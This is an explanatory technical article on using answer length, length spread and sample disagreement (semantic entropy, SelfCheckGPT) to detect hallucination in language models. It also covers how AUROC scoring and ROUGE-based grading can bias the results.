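# Output length and variation across samples as signs of uncertainty and hallucination in language models

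## What length and variation across samples are supposed to show

Large language models write fluently whether or not they have the right answer, so readers can't easily spot mistakes from the prose alone. One family of methods for catching these mistakes uses only the model's outputs, without reference works or access to the model's internals. They are based on how long an answer is and how much the answers differ when the model is asked the same question several times. The idea is that a model tends to write more when it doesn't have the answer, and to give a different answer on each attempt. Whether that holds depends a good deal on the question and on how the model generates text.

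### How a model writes an answer and stops

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the prefix "So long and thanks for". In their example "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program picks one of these, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all", the word "the" rises to 0.77. Answering a question works the same way. Given the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the model should make "Charles" likely, and with "Charles" in place it should make "Darwin" the most probable continuation. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

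The same procedure determines where the answer ends. One of the available tokens marks the end of the text, and generation stops when the program picks that token or when the output reaches the operator's limit. Apart from that limit, the length depends on how probable the end token is at each step, which changes with every token already written. For example, an answer could easily stop after "Charles Darwin" but is unlikely to stop after "Charles Darwin, who".

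The simplest way to pick the next token is greedy decoding, which Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Generation*, define as always using the most probable one. After "So long and thanks for", it always picks "all". Repeated runs therefore give the same answer, which has a length to measure but no variation. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so "all" comes up about 44% of the time and "that" about 8%. Each draw becomes part of the context for the next, so two sampled answers that differ at an early token can end up with different content and lengths.

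A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. It raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. At 0.1, "all" in the example above would get about 95% and "the" nearly all of the rest, which is close to greedy decoding. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use both settings, and many later studies do the same. They draw one answer at temperature 0.1 as an estimate of the model's best answer and grade it as right or wrong. They draw further answers at temperature 1 to measure uncertainty.

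### Uncertainty, error, hallucination and fabrication

A model is uncertain, in the sense used here, when its distribution over answers gives substantial probability to several different ones. Whether a particular answer is wrong depends on the facts, so a model can be uncertain and answer correctly, or answer wrongly without being uncertain. Farquhar's group give the example of a model that, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. The model is equally uncertain whichever answer it gives.

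Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat hallucinations as one kind of error, the plausible falsehood. In their scheme, "Greatings. How kan eye help?" is an error but not a hallucination. When a model works from a source, such as a photograph or a table, the usual test for hallucination is whether the source supports the text. A caption that mentions a dog fails this test if the photograph contains no dog.

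Fabrication is narrower still, and means that the model supplies a specific answer without the knowledge to back it. Farquhar's group call this confabulation and define it as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They distinguish it from mistakes that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives "fabrication" as another name for confabulation in short question answering.

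Methods that compare samples are meant to detect fabrication, but experiments almost always score them on how well they detect errors of every kind, because a grader can check whether an answer is wrong far more easily than why. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of their own results, and regard their scores as a lower bound on how well their method detects confabulations.

### From disagreement to error

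Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, explain the basic inference with two unfinished sentences. Training text mentions Lionel Messi often, so after "Lionel Messi is a" the model may give "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" hardly any. After "John Smith is a" it has little to go on, and the distribution may be flat. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. If the model knows the answer, in the sense that training has tied the question firmly to it, most of the probability falls on that answer.
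2. Sampled answers then mostly repeat it.
3. If the model does not know, the probability spreads over several candidates, and the model answers anyway.
4. Sampled answers then conflict. If the question has a single correct answer, most of them must be wrong when no candidate dominates.
5. An observer who sees only the samples reasons backwards, taking conflict as a sign of error and agreement as a sign of truth.

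The model could write "I don't know", but Kalai's group argue that the tests lead it to answer anyway. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess never scores worse than an abstention, and developers who optimise for these benchmarks end up with models that guess. The group also argue that training on next-word prediction produces such gaps. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, one should expect a model fresh from that training to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthday questions. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears many times. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of this work published in *Nature*, reports that the problem persists in state-of-the-art systems.

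Agreement among samples shows that the model strongly favours an answer, but that answer can be false. Models reproduce some of the misconceptions in their training text, and agreement alone cannot distinguish a well-learned falsehood from a well-learned fact. Models can also favour wrong answers without bad training data. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials, a narrow range that excludes the correct answer, 1. If all ten answers had been the same, they would have formed what researchers call a self-consistent error, which cannot be detected by comparing the samples.

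Disagreement between samples can also mislead, though less badly. If a model is asked to name a French river, ten samples might contain six different correct answers. In *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, Xiao and Wang (2021) split uncertainty about the next token into a part that comes from the choice among suitable tokens and a part that comes from the probability given to unsuitable ones. Only the second part is related to hallucination, and they point out that the mathematics does not imply a monotonic relationship between total uncertainty and hallucination.

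When a question has one correct answer and the samples conflict, at least one of them is wrong. But samples can also agree on a wrong answer. How strongly agreement suggests that the answer is correct depends on how often the model consistently gives the same wrong answer to questions of that kind, which can't be determined from the samples alone.

### Where length comes in

That argument doesn't involve length. The claim that wrong answers run longer started as an observation and has no comparable derivation. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors on three question-answering datasets, found that hallucinated answers tended to be longer than correct ones and more variable in length. A language model labelled the answers, and refusals counted as hallucinations. The paper offers two plausible explanations, which it presents as likely rather than established.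 A model may add context and elaboration to keep a false answer coherent, and an early mistake may lead to further mistakes, each adding more text. *The First Token Knows* (2026), which measures confidence at the start of an answer, already takes the pattern as given and as something to control for, stating that wrong answers "tend to be both longer and lower-confidence".

Sampled answers can differ in content without differing in length. Kalai's group asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew and to use the format DD-MM. Three attempts gave "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three are wrong (the birthday is in autumn), and no two agree, so comparing their content would reveal the fabrication. Each answer is five characters long, so the length spread is zero, just as it would be if the model had given the correct date three times.

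Variation in length can stand in for variation in content only where different answers need different amounts of text. A required format can keep answers the same length even when their content differs. A question about the title of Kalai's dissertation leaves the length open, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's account of the research, reports that one chatbot gave three different wrong titles. Length can also vary while content stays the same, since "The capital of France is Paris" has six times as many words as "Paris" but gives the same answer to someone who asked for the capital.

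### Scoring a signal with AUROC

To compare signals, researchers need a number for how well each one separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual choice is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Despite the name, it has a simple meaning: the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose the score is just the length of the answer, and a model has given six answers:

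| Length in tokens | 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |

Pairing each of the three wrong answers with each of the three right ones gives nine pairs. The 9-token and 12-token wrong answers are each longer than two of the right ones, and the 20-token wrong answer is longer than all three. The wrong answer is therefore longer in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. A perfect signal would have an AUROC of 1, and random guessing would have 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the right answers tend to be longer. Ties count as half, so if all six answers were dates in the DD-MM format, the AUROC for length would be exactly 0.5, even if the wrong answers were wild guesses.

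*HalluCXR* (2026) tests models that interpret chest X-rays and finds that response length predicts hallucination with an AUROC of 0.782 across all models. On targeted questions, which call for short replies, the AUROC drops to 0.449. The paper attributes the drop to these replies varying too little in length to separate hallucinated ones from the rest.

AUROC also doesn't reflect how common errors are, which matters in use. In the table, flagging every answer of 9 tokens or more would catch all three wrong answers and one right one. If right answers were ten times as common, with the same mix of lengths, the AUROC would still be 0.78. But the same rule would flag ten right answers along with the three wrong ones, so most of the warnings would be false alarms.

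### How detection came to rely on repeated samples

The methods grew out of work on translation and speech recognition. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) set out to measure the entropy of a model's distribution over whole output sequences, which is how widely that distribution spreads. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, so they estimated the entropy from a limited set of outputs rather than computing it exactly. They also corrected for length by dividing each output's log-probability by its length, because distributions over long sequences can have higher entropy than distributions over short ones.

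A year later, Xiao and Wang linked uncertainty directly to hallucination in image captions and in sentences that a model wrote from tables. Human annotators judged 99.0% of the table sentences with the lowest average uncertainty to be faithful to the table, compared with 41.3% of those with the highest. Because Xiao and Wang measured uncertainty token by token, they could not separate uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about the phrasing.

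Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, addressed that problem by grouping answers with the same meaning before computing entropy. They called this measure semantic entropy. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treated as three separate answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two lowers it to 0.33, which much better reflects that the model is fairly sure.

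*SelfCheckGPT* followed within weeks and used only the model's text output. Manakul's group had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about individual people, then drew 20 more samples for each and checked every sentence of the original against them. In the best version, a second language model judged whether each sample supported the sentence. This version scored 93.4 out of 100 at finding false sentences, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which, unlike AUROC, depends on how common errors are. The best measure built on GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 87.5. Chance would have given 73.0, since nearly three-quarters of the sentences contained something false.

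The 2024 paper by Farquhar's group combined the two lines of research in a version of semantic entropy that needs no token probabilities because it only counts how many samples share each meaning. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the standard version had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. The counting version performed similarly to the standard one.

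Kuhn's group warned that dividing by length assumes longer answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is sometimes false. *The Illusion of Progress* later used length itself as a detector and found that it often performed about as well as more elaborate methods. *U-Space* (2026), reviewing the work since, describes length as both informative and entangled with the way researchers evaluate uncertainty. For example, if an uncertainty score rises with length and the grader tends to mark long answers wrong, the score will match the grades whether or not the answers are true.

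## Measuring length and variation from a greedy answer and repeated samples

All of these signals come from one greedy answer and, usually, about ten sampled answers to each question. The answers are easy to collect, but seemingly minor decisions, such as whether to include refusals, can each change a score as much as a real change in the model's uncertainty would.

### Collecting the outputs

1. Fix the prompt, including any system prompt and worked examples, and keep it the same for every question and every sample.
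2. Generate one greedy answer. This is the answer that the grader will later mark right or wrong.
3. Draw n sampled answers to the same prompt, each from a fresh start with its own random seed, so that no sample can influence another.
4. For each output, save the text, the tokens, the log-probability of each token if the provider supplies it, and the stop reason, which is either the end token or the length limit.
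5. Compute the scores.

The prompt largely determines how long the answers are. *The Illusion of Progress* asked models to answer "as briefly as possible", and in one version added five worked examples with answers of one or two words. Farquhar and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence" and got answers averaging 96 characters, with a standard deviation of 70. In *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 500 programming problems, eight times each with a system prompt and eight times without. The system prompt typically shortened the outputs and often made their lengths vary less. Length spreads measured under different prompts are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and question.

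Studies that draw the same number of samples can also use different sampling settings. Farquhar's group drew ten at temperature 1, choosing each token from the 50 most probable and from the smallest set holding 90% of the probability. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, also drew ten, but at temperature 0.5 and from only the five most probable tokens, which leaves less room for variation. Farquhar's group did not find their method particularly sensitive to such details, but readers still need the settings to compare scores across studies.

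### The scores

Write L₀ for the length of the greedy answer and L₁ to Lₙ for the lengths of the n sampled answers. Four scores need nothing else:

- Greedy length is L₀.
- Mean sampled length is L̄ = (L₁ + … + Lₙ) / n.
- Length spread is the standard deviation, s = √[Σ(Lᵢ − L̄)² / (n − 1)].
- The gap is L̄ − L₀, which is positive when the sampled answers run longer on average than the greedy one.

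*The Illusion of Progress* calls the first three Len, Mean-Len and Std-Len.

Length-normalised entropy uses the token probabilities. If pᵢₜ is the probability that the model gave to the t-th token of sample i, the score is

H = −(1/n) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ ln pᵢₜ.

The quantity −ln p is small for a token to which the model assigned a high probability and large for one to which it assigned a low probability, so H is the average surprisal per token. Dividing by Lᵢ is Malinin and Gales's correction for length. Farquhar and colleagues also use it, though they concede that it has "little theoretical justification".

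Some measures of confidence already include length. One is the total surprise of the greedy answer, known as its negative log-likelihood. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* that this total is the answer's length multiplied by its average surprise per token.

Semantic entropy is SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), where the sum runs over the meanings c that appear among the samples. Two answers share a meaning if each implies the other, given the question. In the standard version, P(c) is the summed probability of the samples with that meaning, rescaled so that the values of P(c) add up to one. In the counting version, P(c) is the fraction of samples with that meaning.

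Grouping answers by meaning takes judgement. When Farquhar's group asked a model when BSkyB's digital service was launched, some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. These answers are compatible, but the group's procedure treated them as different meanings and scored the model as uncertain. With two samples giving the full date and one giving only the year, the counting version gives 0.64, where most readers would want 0.

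Kumar (2025), in *Detecting Token-Level Hallucinations Using Variance Signals*, uses the variance of token log-probabilities across samples. At each position t the score is

Vₜ = (1/n) Σᵢ (ln pᵢₜ − μₜ)²,

where μₜ is the average of ln pᵢₜ over the samples. Kumar flags a token when Vₜ exceeds 0.5. With only three samples per prompt, as in that study, even the divisor matters: dividing by n − 1 instead of n would make every value half as large again.

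### Three questions worked through

Suppose someone asks a model three questions and draws ten samples for each. The first question is "Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*?", and the model knows the answer. Eight samples read "Jane Austen." and two read "By Jane Austen." If each word and the full stop count as one token each, eight samples are 3 tokens long and two are 4.

The second question is who designed the bandstand in a certain small town. The model guesses, and some samples add a line or two of invented biography. The lengths are 4, 12, 7, 25, 9, 6, 31, 11, 5 and 14 tokens. Four architects appear: one in the samples of 4, 5, 6 and 9 tokens, another in those of 7, 12 and 14, a third in those of 25 and 31, and a fourth in the sample of 11.

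The third question asks for the date the bandstand opened, in the form DD-MM. The ten samples give ten different dates, each three tokens long (day, hyphen, month). The greedy answers to the three questions have 3, 6 and 3 tokens.

| Score | Known answer | Guess | Date in fixed format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy length | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Mean sampled length | 3.2 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| Length spread | 0.42 | 8.9 | 0 |
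| Gap | 0.2 | 6.4 | 0 |
| Number of meanings | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Semantic entropy (counting) | 0 | 1.28 | 2.30 |

Every score separates the known answer from the guess about the architect. Judged by length, the date looks slightly more certain than the known answer, but its semantic entropy is ln 10, or 2.30, the highest value that ten samples can give.

The two scores based on token probabilities also give odd results on the date. Suppose the model picks uniformly at random among 30 days and 12 months. The day then contributes a surprise of ln 30 = 3.40, the hyphen almost nothing and the month ln 12 = 2.48, for a total of 5.89. Dividing by three tokens gives a length-normalised entropy of 1.96. If every sample opened with five predictable words, such as "The bandstand opened there on", the same total would be spread over eight tokens and the score would fall to 0.74, even though the date would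 be just as uncertain.

The variance of token log-probabilities would be zero. Every day has the same probability, 1/30, so ln p for the first token is identical in all ten samples, as it is for the month. The score measures how much the model's confidence varies between samples, not how much its answers vary, so a model that is equally unsure every time gets a low score.

Kumar's results don't show whether the score works in practice, because the study defines a hallucinated token as one whose variance exceeds the threshold. On 100 questions that the supplied passages could not answer, it classified 72% of tokens from GPT-Neo 125M and 27% from Mistral 7B as hallucinated. These figures show that the smaller model's probabilities were less stable, but not how many of its statements were false. Kumar also found that outputs under 15 tokens rarely had meaningful variance, so the score would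 be unsuitable for most short factual answers.

### Separating wording from answers

Length spread mixes variation in wording with variation in the answer itself. A standard result in probability, the law of total variance, separates them.

Let L be the length of a sampled answer and A its meaning. Write m(A) for the average length of answers with that meaning and μ for the average over all answers. Then

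L − μ = [L − m(A)] + [m(A) − μ].

Square both sides and take the average. This produces the average square of each bracket, plus twice the average of their product. For any one meaning, the second bracket is a constant and the first averages to zero, so the product averages to zero as well. What remains is

Var(L) = E[Var(L|A)] + Var(E[L|A]).

The first term is the variance in length among answers with the same meaning, averaged over meanings. It reflects differences in wording. The second term is the variance in average length across meanings.

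For the architect question, the variance is 71.6 (dividing by n here, so that the parts add up exactly). Wording accounts for 5.8 of this and differences between answers for 65.8, mostly because the samples naming the third architect average 28 tokens. The samples for the known answer all have the same meaning, so their small variance comes entirely from wording. For the dates, both terms are zero. The meaning changes from sample to sample, but E[L|A] is 3 for every date, and the second term is above zero only when average length differs between meanings.

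The split can easily mislead with ten samples. A meaning that appears only once has no variation within it, so its entire deviation from the mean length counts as variation between meanings. Even if length had nothing to do with meaning, four groups among ten samples would account for a third of the variance on average (three of the nine degrees of freedom), and ten groups would account for all of it. The split is therefore informative only when several samples share each meaning, which is least likely when the model's guesses vary widely.

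### How noisy ten samples are

A standard deviation computed from ten samples is an estimate. If lengths followed a normal distribution, its relative error would be about 1/√(2(n − 1)), or 24% for n = 10. The 95% confidence interval around the architect question's 8.9 would run from 6.1 to 16.3. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 51 samples.

This hardly matters when comparing 0.42 with 8.9, but it does for questions that are closer together. If two questions have true spreads of 5 and 7 tokens, ten samples of each will put them in the wrong order about one time in six, even if lengths are normally distributed. Such errors pull AUROC towards 0.5, so a weak result for length spread may partly reflect too few samples.

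Response lengths are usually not normally distributed, which makes the problem worse. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) drew 100 responses to each of 1,000 real chat prompts. On average, the standard deviation was slightly larger than the mean, and the 90th-percentile length was 4.6 times the median. The skewness, which is zero for a symmetric distribution, averaged 3.10.

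The paper explains these long tails by differences in the chance of stopping. Early choices lead the model into different kinds of answer, some much less likely to stop at a given token than others. A response that opens a block of structured data, for example, has almost no chance of ending before the block closes. Mixing responses with high and low chances of stopping produces a much heavier tail than any fixed chance per token would, since a fixed chance makes very long outputs exponentially rare.

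For a distribution with heavy tails, the relative error of the standard deviation is roughly ½√(2/(n − 1) + κ/n), where κ is the excess kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that is zero for a normal distribution. A skewness of 3.10 requires κ to be at least 7.6, which raises the error from 24% to about 50%. The approximation is crude with only ten samples, and open-ended chat probably has heavier tails than short factual answers do, but 24% is still probably too low.

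The average distance from the median, which Wang and colleagues use, gives less weight to extreme lengths than the standard deviation does. For the architect question, it is 6.2 tokens. If the longest sample had been 62 tokens long instead of 31, the standard deviation would have almost doubled, to 17.4, while the average distance from the median would have risen by half, to 9.3.

Small samples cause a different problem for semantic entropy by making the estimate too low. A model guessing uniformly among 360 dates has a true entropy of 5.89, but an estimate from counting the answers in ten samples cannot exceed 2.30. Any question on which all ten samples differ gets that score, whether the model is choosing among 30 answers or 300.

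McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed the shortfall on four question-answering datasets, using semantic entropy from 100 samples as the reference. They propose a correction based on a method ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey missed from the number it recorded only once. If k meanings appear among n samples and f of them appear once, the estimated total is kn/(n − f). For the architects this is 4 × 10 / 9, or about 4.4. For the dates f equals n and the formula divides by zero, so McCabe's group instead uses a measure of how strongly the samples imply one another. The corrected estimates came closer to the reference. For Mistral 7B on biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 2.04 to 0.73. *SENECA* (2026), which proposes another small-sample method, notes that unbiased estimators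 of this kind of entropy do not exist in general.

### What counts as length

Tokens are the natural unit for a single model, since generation can stop after each one. But common words are often single tokens, while rare names are split into several, so an unfamiliar surname can raise an answer's token count. Different models also split the same text differently. Counting characters avoids both problems and suits comparisons across models, as in *HalluCXR*.

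Taking logarithms doesn't change the AUROC of greedy length, because the answers stay in the same order, but it does change length spread. Raw spread measures differences in tokens, while the spread of log lengths measures proportional differences. The raw spread is 0.42 for the known answer and 8.9 for the guess, a factor of 21. The log spreads are 0.12 and 0.67, a factor of less than 6. If each of the ten guesses began with the same 20-token preamble, the raw spread would stay at 8.9 and the log spread would drop to 0.25. Logarithms also don't always make lengths normally distributed. In the scheduling study, a log-normal distribution adequately fitted only 60% of prompts, compared with 93% for a version with heavier tails.

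The recorded length of an output that hits the length limit is only a lower bound, so the stop reason should be recorded too. With a limit of 20 tokens, the two longest guesses would both count as 20, and the spread would fall from 8.9 to 5.8. Discarding them would distort the spread more, reducing it to 3.6. In Kumar's experiment, the two smaller models each account for exactly 4,000 token positions over 100 questions, or 40 per question, which matches one of the limits the paper gives. If every sample ran to that limit, the length spread was zero for every question, even where the answers differed.

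Refusals are often longer than the short answers they replace. "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is nine words long, while the answer might be one word. If a 12-token refusal replaced one of the three-token samples about *Pride and Prejudice*, the length spread would rise from 0.42 to 2.8. If all ten samples were the same refusal, both length spread and semantic entropy would be zero, as if the model were certain of an answer.

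In *The Illusion of Progress*, Llama 3.1 8B refused 692 of 3,610 questions from one dataset when the prompt included worked examples and 139 when it didn't. Since the study counts refusals as hallucinations, some of the apparent link between length and hallucination may come from long refusals rather than long false answers. Reporting the scores with and without refusals would show how much of the link is due to refusals.

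Studies of reasoning models must also decide whether to count the trace. Suppose the traces for the architect question had a standard deviation of 300 tokens and varied independently of the answers. The standard deviation of the total length would be √(300² + 8.9²), or about 300.1, so the answers would add almost nothing to it, and traces and answers therefore need separate counts. A sample can also reach the length limit before the trace ends, leaving no answer, and the study needs a rule for whether that sample still counts as one of the ten.

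## Grading answers and removing the effect of length

Experiments with thousands of answers usually label them with a grader that compares each answer with a reference answer from the dataset. If the grader tends to mark long answers wrong even when they are correct, the measured AUROC of length and of any score that rises with length reflects the grader's bias as well as the model's errors.

### How word overlap penalises long answers

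Many studies of hallucination detection grade answers with ROUGE-L, a measure originally meant for summaries. It finds the longest series of words that appear in the same order in the answer and the reference answer, allowing gaps. Recall is the number of words in this series divided by the length of the reference answer, and precision is the same number divided by the length of the answer being graded. Most studies take the harmonic mean of the two, called F1, and count an answer as right if F1 reaches a threshold such as 0.3 or 0.5.

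In an example from *The Illusion of Progress*, a model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replied with a 12-word sentence that named Jane Austen and gave the publication year, 1813. The reference was just "1813", so recall is 1, precision is 1/12 and F1 is 2/13, or 0.15, and the answer fails. An n-word answer that contains a one-word reference scores 2/(n + 1), which drops below 0.3 at six words. The paper reports that this is ROUGE's most frequent type of error, and that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3 whether or not they were true.

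Short wrong answers can also pass. "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes", because one word of two matches.

Overlap grading does the least harm when the answers already look like the references, so its effect depends on the prompt. On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, 7.8% of Mistral 7B's answers passed under ROUGE when the prompt contained no worked examples, and 39.0% of the same answers passed when GPT-4o mini graded them. With the five short worked examples added, the figures were 20.9% under ROUGE and 35.8% under GPT-4o mini. For Llama 3.1 8B with the same examples, they were 28.1% and 29.2%.

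### Random errors and biased errors

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out what grading errors do to AUROC. Let A be the AUROC that perfect grades would give. Let a be the fraction of answers graded right that really are right, and b the fraction graded wrong that really are wrong. Suppose first that the grader's errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, among right answers and among wrong ones. Their result then simplifies to

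A′ = 0.5 + (a + b − 1)(A − 0.5),

where A′ is the AUROC that the experiment measures. If a and b are both 0.9, a score with a true AUROC of 0.8 measures 0.74. Every score shrinks towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the ranking of scores survives as long as a + b is more than 1 and there are enough answers to average out the noise.

There is no common factor if the grader's errors are related to the score. The measured AUROC is too high when the grader is more likely to pass answers that the score rates as certain, regardless of whether they are true, and too low when it is more likely to fail them. Santilli and colleagues call this mutual bias, because the same irrelevant property affects both the score and the grader. More data doesn't remove the error, and its size differs between scores.

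A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose half of 100 answers are long and half are right, with no relation between length and correctness. The grader marks every long answer as wrong and grades the short ones accurately.

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 25, all pass | 25, all fail |
| Wrong | 25, all fail | 25, all fail |

The true AUROC of length is 0.5. But all 25 answers that pass are short, while 50 of the 75 that fail are long. A randomly chosen failed answer is therefore longer than a passed one two-thirds of the time. In the remaining third, both are short, and the tie counts as half. The measured AUROC is 2/3 + 1/6, or about 0.83.

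Suppose a perfect detector gives every wrong answer a higher score than every right one and ignores length. Of the 75 failed answers, 50 are actually wrong and score higher than every passed answer. The other 25 are right and score higher than a passed answer only half the time. The measured AUROC is again 0.83, so a perfect detector and a worthless one get the same result. Worse, a detector that gave a low score to short right answers and a high score to everything else would have a measured AUROC of 1.0 and rank first, although its true AUROC is 0.75.

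Properties other than length can cause this. Santilli and colleagues suggest rare words, which raise many uncertainty scores by making the text less probable and also make overlap with the reference less likely.

### Changing the grader

Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty methods using seven graders. The answers came from four models with about 7 billion parameters each, on four question-answering datasets. People also judged 450 of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, with four judgements per answer. The table gives each grader's agreement with the human judgements as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It also gives the rank correlation between grade and answer length, where a negative value means that longer answers tend to get worse grades.

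| Grader | Kappa with people | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.83 to 0.86 | – |
| Qwen2.5 72B, prompted to judge | 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.0 |
| AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check consistency | 0.82 to 0.87 | −0.1 |
| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1.0 | 0.71 to 0.75 | 0.0 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.47 | −0.7 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.3 | 0.20 to 0.21 | −0.6 |
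| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The prompt asked for a complete sentence, but the references were often just a name or a date. At a threshold of 0.5, nearly every answer gets the same grade, which explains the kappa of 0. Several earlier studies used that threshold.

Answer length, in tokens or characters, competed well with the other methods under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last under the two model graders. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the AUROC of length for Mistral on NQ-Open fell from 0.934 to 0.634 when GPT-4o mini replaced ROUGE. In that case, the choice of grader explains most, but not all, of length's apparent success.

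The clearest evidence of contamination comes from two probes, small classifiers that predict correctness from a model's internal activations. Santilli and colleagues trained one on labels from ROUGE and the other on labels from the prompted judge. The first probe's output correlated with length at 0.7 in absolute value, while the second's showed no correlation. The probes differed only in their training labels, so the first had apparently learned to recognise long answers.

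ROUGE-L recall avoids the length penalty because it doesn't divide by the length of the answer. But a model could list five candidate answers and pass if one of them matched. A model grader's verdicts can depend on the prompt and on the choice of model. If the same model also helps compute the uncertainty score, its mistakes may affect both the grades and the score. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking a model grader against people before using it on a new task.

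### What the human study found

*The Illusion of Progress* made a check of this kind on 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. Three people judged each one. The paper's description of the result contradicts itself: the published version first says that ROUGE has high recall and low precision, and a paragraph later that it misses many errors "despite its high precision". The table supports the first description:

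| Grader | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |

Precision here is the fraction of failed answers that people also judged wrong, and recall is the fraction of wrong answers that the grader failed. The numbers fit a sample of 200 answers, 70 of them wrong. ROUGE failed 67 of the wrong answers and 100 right ones. The model grader also failed 67 of the wrong answers but only 24 right ones, so ROUGE's problem is that it fails too many right answers.

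These rates don't apply to the whole dataset, because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two graders disagreed. If most of the model grader's 24 mistakes were on long answers, length would still seem somewhat better at predicting wrong answers than it is. Overall agreement can't rule this out. The more useful check is to compare how often a grader marks correct answers wrong when they are long and when they are short.

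### Repeating an answer

ROUGE can grade an answer differently even when its content doesn't change. "It is Paris" scores 0.5 against the reference "Paris", so it counts as correct at a threshold of 0.3. Repeating the sentence makes the answer six words long and lowers its score to 0.29, so it counts as wrong.

*The Illusion of Progress* tested the effect of length by repeating the sentences in Mistral's outputs. On NQ-Open, the hallucination detector's measured AUROC rose from 0.852 with no repetition to 0.935 with one repeat and 0.964 with four. Four repeats also raised it on the other two datasets, from 0.842 to 0.948 on SQuAD and from 0.843 to 0.919 on TriviaQA. The detector seemed to improve even though the repetition added no information to the answers.

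The experiment doesn't completely isolate the grader. Its table doesn't name the detector, but two of the three starting values match those of perplexity, the exponential of an answer's average surprise per token. Repeated sentences are easy to predict, so repetition would change perplexity as well as the grades.

### Scores that follow length

Mutual bias also requires the score to be related to length, and many scores are. *The Illusion of Progress* reports the correlations in the first two columns below. The last two columns give each score's AUROC for Mistral on NQ-Open, without worked examples, under both graders.

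| Score | Correlation with length, Llama | Correlation with length, Mistral | AUROC, ROUGE | AUROC, model grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenscore | 0.826 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| eRank | 0.763 | 0.803 | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.436 | 0.631 | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Perplexity | 0.841 | −0.423 | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.305 | −0.753 | 0.718 | 0.645 |

Eigenscore, from *INSIDE*, measures how much the model's internal representations differ between samples. The eRank score measures how many directions those representations spread over, and it can't exceed the number of tokens used to compute it. Semantic entropy ranks fourth of the five under ROUGE and first under the model grader. Perplexity falls the most. The paper reports a fall of 45.9%, but it divides the difference by the lower figure. Relative to the starting value, the fall is 31%.

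The paper concludes that sophisticated methods "primarily capture length effects". A correlation with length doesn't establish this by itself, because any score that detects errors will correlate somewhat with length if wrong answers are longer. But if length and a score each had an AUROC of 0.7 and had only correctness in common, their correlation would be about 0.12 (with normally distributed values and equally many right and wrong answers). Eigenscore's correlation of 0.894 is much higher, so it needs another explanation. Part of it could reflect real uncertainty, because a model that is unsure may write longer and more varied answers even when it is right.

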